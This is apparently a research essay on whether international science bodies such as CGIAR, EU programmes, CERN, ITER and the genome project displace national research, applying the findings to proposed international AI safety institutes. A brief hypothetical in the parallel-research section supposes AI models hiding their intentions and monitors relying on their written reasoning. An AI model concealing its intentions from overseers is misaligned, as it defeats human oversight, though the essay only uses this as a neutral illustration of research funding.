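Farming provides the most direct evidence on how national budgets respond. CGIAR, originally the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, has supported international research centres for poorer countries since 1971. It started with four centres and now has 13, according to *Rekindling the Slow Magic of Agricultural R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. Donors developed the centres to complement national agricultural research, as *International initiatives in Agricultural R&D* (2006) describes, but governments could easily have treated them as a replacement.

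In *The International Agricultural Research Centers*, Evenson (1987) tested whether countries cut or increased their own research in response to the centres' work. Evenson, an economist at Yale, reasoned that a sensible planner would free ride and cut domestic research if a centre bred a crop that already suited the country's climate. If the crop nearly suited the climate but needed more work, the planner would spend more at home to adapt it.

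Evenson used data on 24 developing countries, with averages for 1972–75 and 1976–80 and separate annual figures for 1962–82. He used two-stage least squares to try to separate the effect of foreign aid on national research from the effect of national research on aid. The model also allowed for each crop's production, trade and importance to the economy.

An extra $1 million for the centres' research on field crops raised national research spending on those crops by about $229,000 a year across the 24 countries, in 1980 dollars. Evenson couldn't measure how quickly the effect faded, but he considered ten years a conservative estimate of how long it lasted, which would bring the total to $2.29 million. This suggests that governments were adapting the centres' research more than free riding on it. They also spent more when neighbouring countries with similar climates hired crop scientists.

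When donors gave national programmes $1 million in general research aid, total national research spending rose by only about $336,000. Spending on field crops rose by more than the grant, but governments cut research on livestock and horticulture. For World Bank aid, the net increase was $222,000. Evenson concluded that a donor who wanted more national research would do better to fund the international centres. That depends on the effect of funding the centres lasting, because general aid produced the larger increase in the first year.

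Small countries barely changed their spending on field crops in response to the centres, and Evenson found no effect for cassava in any country. The centres were also small compared with the national systems, accounting for about 4% of research spending on wheat and 7% on rice.

The study has serious weaknesses. CGIAR commissioned it as part of a review of its own impact. Most of the countries couldn't say how much they spent on each crop, so Evenson divided their research budgets by counting scientific publications and used Brazilian figures to convert the counts into costs. Evenson also treated the centres' spending as independent of national decisions, although donors may have favoured crops that governments were already becoming interested in.

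The estimates for sweet potatoes are a reason for particular caution. An extra $1 million at the centres apparently led to another $1 million of national spending within a year or two, but the centres had achieved relatively little with the crop, so it is hard to see what national scientists were adapting. Evenson measured the centres' work by a running total of their spending, which can only go up, and national budgets were growing quickly in the same period, so some of the apparent effect may just reflect both rising at once. In Asia, spending on agricultural research in 1980 was nearly seven times its 1959 level.

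Evenson's results on harvests give less support to the idea that the centres complement national work. Evenson estimated whether research at the centres made national work more productive, counting both national research and the advisers who teach farmers new methods. In places with the same climate as the centre, 17 of the 24 estimates were negative, 12 of them significantly. Only one, for wheat, was positive and even marginally significant. So where a centre's crops were ready to use, the two kinds of effort were mostly substitutes. In other climates the results were mixed, with national and international research reinforcing each other for sorghum and beans but not for wheat or potatoes.

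So governments spent more on their own research even where the centres may have made it less valuable. This may still have been a good decision, because national research can be worth funding even if it substitutes for the centres' work. Evenson estimated that national cereal research returned about 35% a year for a country that spent 0.5% of the crop's value on it.

Evenson thought countries without strong national programmes gained less from the centres' basic science, because only countries with researchers who could build on it could use it. The harvest results suggest the opposite for finished crops in matching climates, where a strong national programme reduced what the centre could add. IAASTD's *North America and Europe (NAE) Report*, part of an international assessment of agricultural science, attributes half or more of local productivity gains in recent decades to technology developed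 elsewhere. It also describes China, India and Brazil as having built up basic research, while the poorest countries still relied on adapting what others had found.

Later budgets are harder to interpret. IAASTD reports that public spending on agricultural research per person in developing countries rose from $2.12 in 1981 to $2.72 in 2000, but fell in sub-Saharan Africa. That region has some of the poorest countries, so the fall could be a sign of free riding or of governments running short of money. Rich countries cut spending on both their own agricultural research and international agricultural research, according to the SoAR Foundation's *Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (2020). They don't seem to have been replacing one with the other, and had probably lost interest in agricultural research altogether.

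### European research money

The European Union funds research through multi-year Framework Programmes. The present one, Horizon Europe, spends about €13 billion a year, and EU research money amounts to about a tenth of what the member governments spend themselves, according to Gros (2025), in *Can Horizon Europe help to close the competitiveness gap?*

Britain is the clearest example of European money replacing national money, because the Treasury's rules required it. Under a policy called attribution, the Treasury charged the cost of EU research to whichever ministry would otherwise have done the work. Times Higher Education's *Battle for national science* (1998) reported that every pound a department spent on the Framework Programme came out of its own research budget. Save British Science's *The funding of research through the Framework Programmes of European Union* (2002) reported that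 the British contribution grew from 2% of the government's research spending in 1986 to about 5%, or £371 million, in 2001–02.

Save British Science was a lobby group that wanted to end the policy, and it didn't measure how far ministries' budgets fell. Ministers could ask for extra money to soften the cut. British researchers also won back roughly the share of the programme that Britain paid in, so the rule mainly changed who chose the projects. The group also complained that EU grants added only 20% for overheads such as heating and lighting, compared with 46% for national grants. Universities had to cover the rest, so European projects relied on some British funding while displacing other British funding.

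Most other member countries paid their EU contributions out of general government spending rather than charging them to particular ministries. The British cuts therefore came from an accounting rule and are weak evidence about whether European and British research served the same purpose.

A country that takes part in less international research doesn't necessarily do more of its own. The British government had set aside money for Horizon Europe and promised to spend it on domestic alternatives if the country couldn't join. Instead, £1.6 billion went back to the Treasury, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *The surrender of the £1.6bn*.

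The EU as a whole shows little sign of free riding. In theory small countries should do it most, since so much of the benefit from their research goes abroad, but Gros observes that some of the smaller member states are among the biggest spenders for their size and haven't cut support for this reason. Denmark budgeted €627 per person for research in 2025, compared with €553 in Germany, according to Eurostat's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years*. Total government research budgets grew by about 60% between 2015 and 2025. We can't tell from this what governments would have spent without the Framework Programmes, and rich countries with strong technology companies have other reasons to fund research.

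Gros also finds that governments have resisted most attempts to divide research between them. The EU called for coordination of national science policies in 1974 and has launched several schemes since, with limited results. National laboratories and industries put their own interests first, so governments kept funding their own priorities. This protects national research budgets from being displaced by international programmes, but countries may go on duplicating each other's work.

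The most careful statistical studies look at companies rather than governments. Czarnitzki and Lopes-Bento (2014) compared German firms that had received grants with similar firms that hadn't, and concluded that national and European policies were complements. In an earlier version, *Innovation subsidies*, firms with both kinds of grant showed the largest increase in research spending, and among firms with only one, European grants had the larger effect. The main weakness is that firms that can win two grants may have had better ideas from the start, and this kind of comparison can't fully correct for that.

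In *Do research subsidies crowd out private R&D of large firms?*, Szücs (2020) got a less encouraging result for the world's largest research companies. Szücs combined their accounts with data on three Framework Programmes and compared changes in spending at firms with and without EU grants. On average the grants did not increase the companies' own research budgets, but they did for the smaller firms in the sample and for firms that already did a lot of research relative to their size. The increase at research-intensive firms is roughly what Cohen and Levinthal would have expected, although these firms may simply have had more projects waiting for money.

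Regional programmes also seem to matter. Acebo and colleagues (2023) followed 10,045 Spanish firms from 2004 to 2016 and measured what they produced as well as what they spent. Regional and national grants reinforced each other, and so did regional, national and European grants combined. A European grant combined with only one of the other two showed no such effect. Following the same firms over time is an advantage over a single survey, but the findings cover only commercial innovation in one country.

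These three studies show that companies can use national and European research money together, but not whether governments cut their own research budgets when the European money arrived.

Some evidence also suggests that European programmes work best for countries that are already strong in research. The UK government's *Evaluation of UK participation in H2020*, the programme before Horizon Europe, found that British papers from the programme were cited more often than the same scientists' other work. Interviewees credited access to expertise and facilities that Britain didn't fully have. The scientists may also have saved their best ideas for these large grants. According to The Brussels Times' *EU funding in research generates economic growth, says new report*, EU auditors concluded in 2022 that a country's own research investment was the crucial factor in its performance. Applicants from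 weaker research countries succeeded 18% of the time in 2021–24, against an EU average of 20.3%. The gap is modest, but it doesn't account for researchers who never applied.

### How far this applies to AI

Evenson's distinction between finished and unfinished technology is probably the most useful part of this evidence for AI. A wheat variety bred for one climate may fail in another, but a copy of an AI model behaves the same way wherever it runs. If an international institute finds that a model can write dangerous computer viruses, the finding holds in every country, and governments could reasonably cut their own tests for that ability. Research on how the same model affects schools, courts or elections needs much more local work, so an international institute would be more likely to increase national spending on it, provided governments could hire people to do it.

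Private spending complicates the comparison between the European studies and AI. Gros notes that companies carry out about 70% of research in the EU, so the studies already cover a place where business spends more than government. But the imbalance is greater in AI, where a few companies control most of the equipment and models. A government thinking of closing its safety programme might be relying on those companies rather than on any international body. Szücs's results are also ambiguous for AI. Leading developers are among the largest firms, which on average didn't spend more when they received grants, but they are also unusually research-intensive, like the firms that did.

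Secrecy would reduce free riding by outsiders, since a government can't use results it isn't allowed to see, but it wouldn't stop members from free riding on each other. It would also make the results harder to learn from. If an institute shared a model's test score but kept the method secret, a national team would have little to check or adapt, and much of the benefit of having that team would disappear. The evidence from crop research offers little guidance on secrecy, because the centres were useful only if farmers could get the seeds.

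Whether countries cut their own research may depend most on the size of the international institution. CGIAR's centres and the EU's programmes have both been small compared with national research. The proposed CERN for AI would have a yearly budget almost as large as all of Horizon Europe's, for a single technology. A government that paid for its own wheat breeders alongside a small international centre might reconsider funding its own AI laboratory if it also had to pay its share of that budget.

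## What happened to national laboratories when physics, fusion and genomics became international?

In December 1970 the British government agreed to help pay for a large new particle accelerator at CERN, and by the summer of 1978 it had shut both of Britain's own. West Germany also helped pay for the CERN accelerator, but its national laboratory in Hamburg kept running particle physics experiments until 2007. Both countries belonged to CERN under the same rules, so membership alone can't explain why their laboratories fared differently.

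An accelerator drives particles smaller than an atom to nearly the speed of light and crashes them into a target or into each other. Higher energies can reveal new kinds of particle, but they usually need a bigger machine, which is useless until it is complete. This probably made particle physics the field where an international laboratory was most likely to replace national ones.

### Why European governments founded CERN

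Kowarski (1961), one of the physicists who planned CERN, wrote in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* that both scientists and politicians wanted something like it after the Second World War. The scientists wanted equipment they couldn't afford, and the politicians wanted joint projects that would show Europe was uniting. Physicists in California began making discoveries with a powerful new accelerator in 1947, and by about 1950 no European government seemed willing to pay to keep up.

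The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first public proposal for what became CERN in December 1949, in a message to a conference in Lausanne. He wanted an international laboratory with more money than any national laboratory, so that it could take on work too large for a single country. Six months later the American physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to UNESCO, whose members agreed to support regional laboratories in "fields where the effort of any one country in the region is insufficient". The founders' stated aim was therefore to add to national research.

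The physicists planning a joint European laboratory still had to pick a field. Atomic energy attracted public money, but it also made governments secretive. Kowarski explains that the physicists therefore chose high-energy particles, which were close enough to atomic research to benefit national programmes but far enough from uranium fission for governments to share. Seifert, a blogger who wants to help create a CERN for AI, suspects that American officials also hoped a joint laboratory without reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. That may be right, but Seifert admits that the account is pieced together from inferences.

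Some experts wanted to build CERN around an existing national centre, such as Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. The planners preferred a new site that would obviously belong to everyone, but they relied on national laboratories while they waited for it. CERN's theorists worked in Copenhagen, and its young experimenters trained in Liverpool and Uppsala. National and international physics were complements in these years, because CERN had no machine of its own and needed national laboratories to train its staff.

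Twelve governments signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Under Article II, the organisation must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Members can withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. They can choose which programmes to join but must take part in at least one of the basic ones.

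Article II also requires CERN to cooperate as fully as possible with laboratories in its member countries and to try to avoid duplicating their research. This duty applies only to CERN, so a member government is free to close its own laboratory and rely on CERN's.

### Britain's two accelerators

Nimrod, a proton accelerator at the Rutherford Laboratory in Oxfordshire, cost about £11 million and began operating in 1964. NINA, at Daresbury in Cheshire, accelerated electrons. Nimrod reached 7 GeV (billion electronvolts), while CERN was planning a machine that would reach 300 GeV.

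Britain withdrew from that project in 1968. In December 1970 Margaret Thatcher, the minister responsible for science, announced that the country would take part after all, "without additional public expenditure" (Hansard, 1970). Two weeks later she told MPs that the Science Research Council, which funded most British physics, would find the money by cutting its particle physics programme, mainly at Rutherford and Daresbury. The council was spending about £20 million a year on particle physics, including the CERN subscription (Hansard, 1970). Thatcher didn't expect much effect on scientists' jobs, because they would still need to prepare their experiments in Britain.

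As a result, Britain was planning six years later to give up both accelerators "in favour of CERN", wrote the council's chairman, Sam Edwards (1976), in *Funding of Physics in Britain*. A scientist who used NINA recalls in STFC's *The Early Days of NINA SRS* that its operators switched it off at midnight on 31 March 1977. Nimrod ran for the last time in June 1978.

So Britain did close both machines because of CERN, but only partly to pay for it. Shirley Williams, a later minister, told Parliament in February 1978 that international facilities had made the closures possible and that the savings would help other research, particularly engineering (Hansard (1978)). The science budget had stopped growing by then, and the government's advisers wanted to move money from expensive physics to subjects such as medicine and agriculture. We can't tell how much of the savings went to CERN.

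Discoveries at the highest energies require the most powerful machine, so CERN's new accelerator could replace Britain's Nimrod, but Britain still needed its own physicists. Edwards warned of a "serious risk of imbalance" between what Britain paid CERN and what it had left for the experiments and apparatus that would make the payment worthwhile.

Suppose, for example, that a country has a fixed budget of 100 for particle physics, and its benefit is the square root of the product of its international subscription and its spending at home. If it spends 50 on each, the benefit is 50. If the subscription rises to 80, home spending falls to 20 and the benefit falls to 40. The two kinds of spending are complements throughout, but because the budget is fixed, raising one lowers the other.

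Britain couldn't correct the imbalance alone, because CERN's members set its budget together and on their own timetable. The falling pound also made the subscription harder to pay. CERN's council agreed to cut its budgets by 3% a year, which helped somewhat. In the 1980s the subscription itself came under pressure. Stevenson, in *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN*, reported that Britain might give up particle physics altogether, but it stayed in CERN.

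Both British laboratories stayed open after their accelerators shut down, and each built a new machine that did not compete with CERN. Electrons give off intense light when a machine bends their path, and researchers at Daresbury had been using the light from NINA to study molecules. Their work helped make the case for a new machine built just to produce this light. At Rutherford, engineers reused Nimrod's large hall and some of its parts for a neutron source, according to STFC.

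### How DESY survived

The Hamburg laboratory, DESY, avoided competing with CERN from the beginning. According to CERN Courier, German physicists agreed at a 1956 conference in Geneva to concentrate their efforts at a single site that could compete internationally and complement CERN's programme. They founded DESY in 1959 and chose to accelerate electrons, since CERN was building a proton machine. The two kinds of machine suit different experiments because protons are made of smaller particles and electrons, as far as anyone knows, are not.

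Around 1977, CERN and the German laboratory DESY both proposed a machine to collide electrons with protons. *The end of the HERA era* (Harris, 2007) describes how a committee of European physicists resolved the conflict by recommending that CERN collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, and leave the electron-proton machine to DESY. Germany asked other countries for a third of the DM 600 million that DESY's collider, HERA, was expected to cost. This seemed unrealistic until Italy's national laboratory promised DM 100 million. More than 1,200 scientists from 25 countries eventually worked on HERA's experiments.

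HERA ran from 1992 to 2007, and its measurements of the inside of the proton helped physicists predict what they would see at CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The national laboratory complemented the international one by making it more useful. This was possible because physics needed more than one kind of machine and the physicists agreed on who would build each one.

The German laboratory DESY closed its HERA collider and no longer runs a particle physics machine. Heinze, Hallonsten and Heinecke (2017), in *Turning the Ship*, write that as accelerators grew larger and more expensive, national programmes were "increasingly substituted by international efforts". They list the United States, Germany, Britain and Russia among the countries that cut their own accelerator-based particle physics. Germany was paying CERN €150–180 million a year in the early 2000s, while funding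 for particle physics at DESY gradually declined.

DESY changed direction partly because of CERN and partly because chemists, biologists and materials scientists had discovered how useful an accelerator's light could be. The number of outside researchers using that light at DESY rose from 718 in 1992 to 1,700 in 2007. The German government declined to fund the next big particle collider that DESY's physicists wanted, but paid for a large X-ray laser. Heinze and colleagues see this as part of a general shift in science budgets from nuclear and particle physics to the study of materials and life. DESY might have changed direction without CERN, though probably more slowly.

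### The American attempts to compete

The United States was rich enough to try to match CERN by itself. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, broke ground on a proton collider called ISABELLE in October 1978. By 1981 it was having trouble with the magnets and had to redesign the machine. Meanwhile, CERN discovered the W and Z particles, which physicists had been hoping to find for years.

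In 1983 an expert panel voted 10 to 7 to abandon Brookhaven's half-finished collider, on which the government had spent $200 million. Physics Today's *DOE answers to Congress as it officially kills Brookhaven CBA* attributed the collider's fate to CERN's success as well as the project's own delays. CERN's discoveries had made a national machine that would finish later less valuable. Some of the money still proved useful, because the tunnel later housed a collider for heavy atomic nuclei, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *The long road from ISABELLE to RHIC*. That collider started up in 2000 and did different work from CERN's machines.

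The panel had in mind a much bigger project, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), with a ring 87 kilometres around, more than three times the length of the LHC's. President Reagan approved it in January 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. Within four years the estimate rose to $5.9 billion and then $8.3 billion. In June 1993, *Federal Research* (1993), a report by the GAO, the government's auditors, said the cost would exceed $11 billion. Congress cancelled the project that October. By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas, the host state, another $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994).

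The House of Representatives had tried to make other countries pay a fifth of the cost of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), but very little foreign money arrived. In *A bridge too far*, Riordan (2016) attributes this to the Reagan administration's promotion of the SSC as a means of restoring American leadership, which meant other countries could join only as junior partners. He concludes that the machine was too large for one nation, however wealthy.

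There is a good case that the SSC was simply too large. Riordan also thinks a more modest collider at Fermilab, an existing laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived, and estimates that building at a new site in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost. Congress was looking for spending to cut, too. AIP, which covered the debate for physicists, quoted a new member who thought voting against the SSC would show that Congress was serious about cutting waste. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against national projects in general than it first appears.

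CERN's plans for the LHC, a cheaper international alternative, may have helped keep the SSC expensive. In 1990 some physicists wanted to save money by reducing the SSC's energy. But opponents were already asking why the United States didn't just join the LHC, and a smaller SSC would have made that question harder to answer.

The LHC's estimated cost also rose, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and the full bill, including labour and donated equipment, came to nearly $10 billion. But CERN's managers could work out such problems with a council of member governments, whereas the SSC's managers had to win a vote in Congress every year. The LHC also had money or equipment from more than 20 countries, including the United States. After the SSC was cancelled, the LHC was the only candidate for a new high-energy collider of its type.

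CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring of about 91 kilometres. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, reports that the scientific case is settled but the funding is not. German officials said in 2024 that their country couldn't afford to pay more for it. The members face Edwards's problem again on a larger scale, since any increase in their subscriptions may come out of research at home, and this time they have few national particle accelerators left to close.

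### Fusion

Fusion reactors are meant to produce power by joining light atoms together. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build ITER, a very large experimental fusion reactor, in the south of France. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. The members contribute mostly components made by their own companies and laboratories, so they spend much of the money at home.

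ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion building the machine and to switch it on in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion. In 2024 its managers asked for another €5 billion and moved the start of research to 2034, with full fusion fuel to follow in 2039.

ITER and national fusion research complement each other scientifically. Smaller machines in several countries have tested materials and control methods for ITER, and engineers replaced the whole inner wall of a European reactor in England to test the metals chosen for it. These experiments make ITER less risky, and their results matter more because a larger reactor is being built.

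ITER has competed with national fusion laboratories for money, above all in the United States. Congress pulled the country out of an earlier ITER design in the late 1990s, and the United States rejoined in 2003. For 2008 Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million that ITER was supposed to get, and senators tried several times in the following decade to end the payments. Supporters of domestic research had reason to worry, because ITER and domestic fusion work were funded from the same budget. In early 2012 the Obama administration proposed to raise ITER's share from $105 million to $150 million, cut the rest of the fusion programme by about a sixth, and close Alcator C-Mod, a fusion machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Congress kept C-Mod going for a while, but it shut down in September 2016.

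Nimrod gave way to a better accelerator that British physicists could use, but C-Mod lost its funding to ITER, which was still years from producing anything. The two competed because of how the American government divided its money, and the competition began long before ITER could have replaced any national experiment. MIT researchers later helped found a company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, to build a smaller reactor with private money. ITER's delays have made such efforts more attractive and given governments a reason to keep their own programmes.

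### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of reading the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. It had no central laboratory and didn't need one, because teams could work on different chromosomes independently. About 20 centres in six countries (the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China) shared the work. The Sanger Centre, near Cambridge, read nearly a third of the sequence, Japanese and German teams led on chromosome 21, and a French centre took chromosome 14. The American government had planned on about $3 billion over 15 years, and the project finished in 2003, two years early.

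Centres reading different stretches of DNA were closer to complements than substitutes, because a scientist looking for the cause of a disease often doesn't know which chromosome to search and wants all of them. If two centres had read the same stretch, the second reading would have been useful only as a check on the first. The project's leaders therefore had to make sure that centres declared what they were working on and that everyone could see the results.

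At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the centres sequencing the human genome agreed to put any stretch of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters on the internet, preferably within 24 hours. Scientists normally keep data to themselves until they have published a paper. Daily release let centres spot each other's mistakes and avoid repeating work, and it made the sequence harder to patent. Germany, France and Japan had data policies that conflicted with the rule, but they had to make exceptions to stay in the project because the main American health research agency and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, were paying for about 90% of the human sequencing.

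The project also had a commercial rival, the American company Celera, which announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome faster and sell access to its database. Wellcome responded by greatly increasing the Sanger Centre's funding, and the public centres sped up. Anyone could use their data, and Celera did, as did scientists in all the countries that had paid nothing. Such free riding is expected with a public good, but it did little damage because two funders were willing to pay most of the cost.

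The larger national centres grew because of the Human Genome Project, since funders wanted speed and gave most of the work to a few big centres. No government had to choose between funding a domestic laboratory and a foreign one, because each contributed to the international effort through its own laboratory.

### Which case is AI most like?

Supplying compute to scientists is most like the genome project because it doesn't require a single site. Governments can put chips in many places and let researchers use them from anywhere. Members of a joint computing centre might still close their national centres if both were funded from the same budget. That would matter less than losing an accelerator, as long as researchers at home could get as much computing time as before.

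Institutes can also divide up risk research and model testing by studying different risks or testing in different languages, much as the genome centres took different chromosomes. But genome scientists knew roughly how long the genome was and could tell when they had finished. Nobody has a complete list of AI's risks, so there will be more disagreement about who should study what. A 24-hour release rule would suit many test results, but it would be reckless to apply it to a newly discovered way of getting a model to help design a weapon.

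Building frontier AI is closer to building colliders, since two half-funded projects can't do the work of one, but the comparison is loose. Developers can train one model across several data centres, while a collider's ring has to be in one place. Accelerators also stay useful for decades, and CERN uses its older ones to supply particles to its newest. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a joint project would have to keep asking its members for large sums. Supporters of the Superconducting Super Collider had to ask Congress for money every year, and Congress eventually cancelled the project.

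A public AI project would also compete with companies that are already ahead. That would put it in a worse position than the genome centres, which had an eight-year start on Celera. The project might have more in common with ISABELLE, whose rivals made the big discoveries while its builders were still fixing the magnets.

Frazier has doubts about a CERN for AI because AI has the military and commercial value that particle physics largely lacked. CERN's founders faced a similar problem with atomic energy and solved it by choosing a related subject instead. The equivalent for AI might be a safety laboratory like the one Jones considered, which would not need to build models. Governments might not consider its work harmless enough to share, though, because a good test of whether a model can break into computer networks is also useful to someone training it to do so.

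Whatever the task, members' budget rules could still make national and international research compete for money when they would otherwise complement each other, as happened in Britain and in American fusion research. A government joining an international AI laboratory could guard against this with either of two measures that Britain did not take in 1970. It could pay the subscription from a separate fund or, before agreeing to join, set aside money for its own researchers to use the laboratory.

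## Is it wasteful for several programmes to study the same problem?

Two teams that study the same problem don't always do the same work. CERN's founding convention does require the laboratory to try to avoid duplicating its members' research, and Zhang and colleagues hoped a joint AI institute would reduce duplicate spending on equipment.

Suppose the British and Japanese AI safety institutes both want to know whether a new model could help someone break into a bank's computers. Unknowingly running the same test on the same model would be duplication, and one institute would have wasted its money. Rerunning the British test in Japan to check the result would be replication. Using a different method, such as studying the model's inner workings instead of giving it hacking tasks, would be diversification.

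Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, assume that the best-effort rule applies to parallel research, so repeating a discovery adds nothing. They treat independent confirmation separately. They still think society should generally fund several projects on an important problem, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The exception is when one large project would be so much more productive that the gain outweighs the benefit of variety.

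Replication works best when the teams differ. If a test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, two independent tests will both miss it only 4% of the time. But if the first team missed it because its questions were badly chosen, a second team using the same questions will probably miss it too. Scientists have little reason to replicate each other's work, because prestige goes to whoever makes a discovery first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that this reward system discourages replication throughout science. Governments that want AI test results checked will therefore probably have to fund replication specifically.

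### Nelson's fighter planes

In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson made an influential case for parallel research, using the example of an air force that needs a new fighter plane. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives the figures for this example. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing the plane takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

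With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90. With two, the chance of having only poor designs falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the expected cost is 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88. The second prototype lowers the air force's expected cost by 2 million, even though it will probably be thrown away.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
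|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The air force should build three if each month of waiting costs it $1 million. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

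Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the plane takes 65.7 months. Parallel work is still better if a month's delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, but trying the designs in turn is better if it costs less than about $500,000. So the case for running several AI safety programmes at once depends partly on how soon governments expect to need the results.

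The atomic bomb is a famous example of parallel research. In May 1942 the American authorities were supporting five ways of producing the material for it, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. Experts had rated centrifuges among the best options in December 1941, but the method proved too difficult and the authorities cancelled the plant less than a year later. A government that had backed only centrifuges would have lost time. However, all five methods were part of one national project, so a single institution can pursue several approaches if its managers are willing to pay for them.

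In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier paper for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Much research on AI's risks seems to fit these conditions, since a team can often test a new safety method cheaply on a small model.

### When programmes share a mistake

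Nelson's calculation assumes that one poor design tells you nothing about the next. Research programmes are often less independent than that.

Suppose five programmes each look for a reliable way to tell when an AI model is hiding its intentions, and each has a 20% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one succeeds.

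Now suppose all five assume that a model's written reasoning shows what it is trying to do. This assumption has a 50% chance of being wrong, in which case they all fail. If it is right, each has a 40% chance of success. Each programme still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46%.

| Number of programmes | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
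|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | Just under 50% |

Going from five programmes that share the assumption to ten raises the overall chance of success by less than four percentage points. Replacing one of the original five with a programme that doesn't depend on the assumption, and has a 20% chance of success, raises the overall chance by almost nine points, to 55%. A funder would therefore gain more by replacing that one programme than by adding five that share the assumption.

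Parallel programmes are substitutes here even when they are independent. A national programme working alone adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. If an international programme is already working on the problem, the national one adds 16 points when the two are independent and 12 when they share the assumption. The national programme may still be worth funding. If a solution is worth 100 and each programme costs 10, it makes sense to fund four independent programmes but only two that share the assumption.

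The figures also depend on the assumption that one success is enough. Scherer notes that the case for parallel work is stronger when further successes also have value. They probably do for many AI safety methods, since two imperfect ways of detecting deception may catch different cases.

### Dividing researchers between approaches

Philosophers of science have studied how a community should divide its researchers when one approach looks better than another. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to work out the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use them, and the problem remains unsolved because only guesswork would have succeeded.

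In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. If N researchers are split between two methods, the best number to put on the more promising one is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k), where p₁ is the value of p for that method and p₂ is the value for the other. If the result is more than N, everyone should use the more promising method.

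Suppose the two methods have maximum chances of 50% and 30%, and k is 0.05. With 100 researchers, the best division is about 55 to 45, which gives a 74% chance of success (Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can succeed). Putting all 100 on the better method gives only about 50%. But if there are only ten researchers, they should all use the better method, because even the tenth adds more to the chance of success there than on the other method.

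If ten national programmes have ten researchers each and consider only their own staff, each will sensibly choose the more promising method. All 100 researchers will then work on the same method, with a 50% chance of success. An agreement to divide the work could raise that chance to 74%. An international body could arrange such an agreement without employing any of the researchers, and this would make the national programmes more valuable.

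Kitcher thought ambition might solve the problem without any agreement among scientists. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance at a prize, some scientists will move to the less popular method because it has less competition. In the example with 100 researchers, about 66 would stay with the better method, giving a 73% chance of success. Michael Strevens developed a related argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which explains the custom of rewarding only the first discoverer as a way of dividing effort among research programmes for society's benefit.

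Dasgupta and Maskin are less optimistic about prizes. A team that moves to an unusual project raises the chance that somebody will succeed where others fail. That helps society, but the team gets nothing if a rival wins, so teams choose projects too similar to their rivals'. The example fits both views, since the prize draws some people away from the popular method but leaves 66 there when 55 would be better.

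A research summary also called *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that slightly relaxing two of the main assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models leads to very different behaviour. So the models are probably a better guide to why researchers crowd together than to how many of them a government should move.

### Should the programmes share their results?

If programmes benefit from being different, it might seem better for them to communicate less. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman found some support for this in computer simulations.

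Zollman starts with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. The new treatment is better, but only two of them believe this and test it. There is a 16% chance that both get misleading results. If all four then share what they know, they all conclude that the old treatment is better and stop testing the new one, so they never discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about the other tester's bad result, she would have remained slightly in favour of the new treatment and tested it again.

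The simulations used small groups, mostly of about ten researchers or fewer. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours reached the truth more often than groups in which everyone shared results with everyone. They took much longer, though, because accurate results also spread slowly.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with different numbers and found that the benefit of limited communication mostly disappeared. In Zollman's version, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time and vanished at 52.5%.

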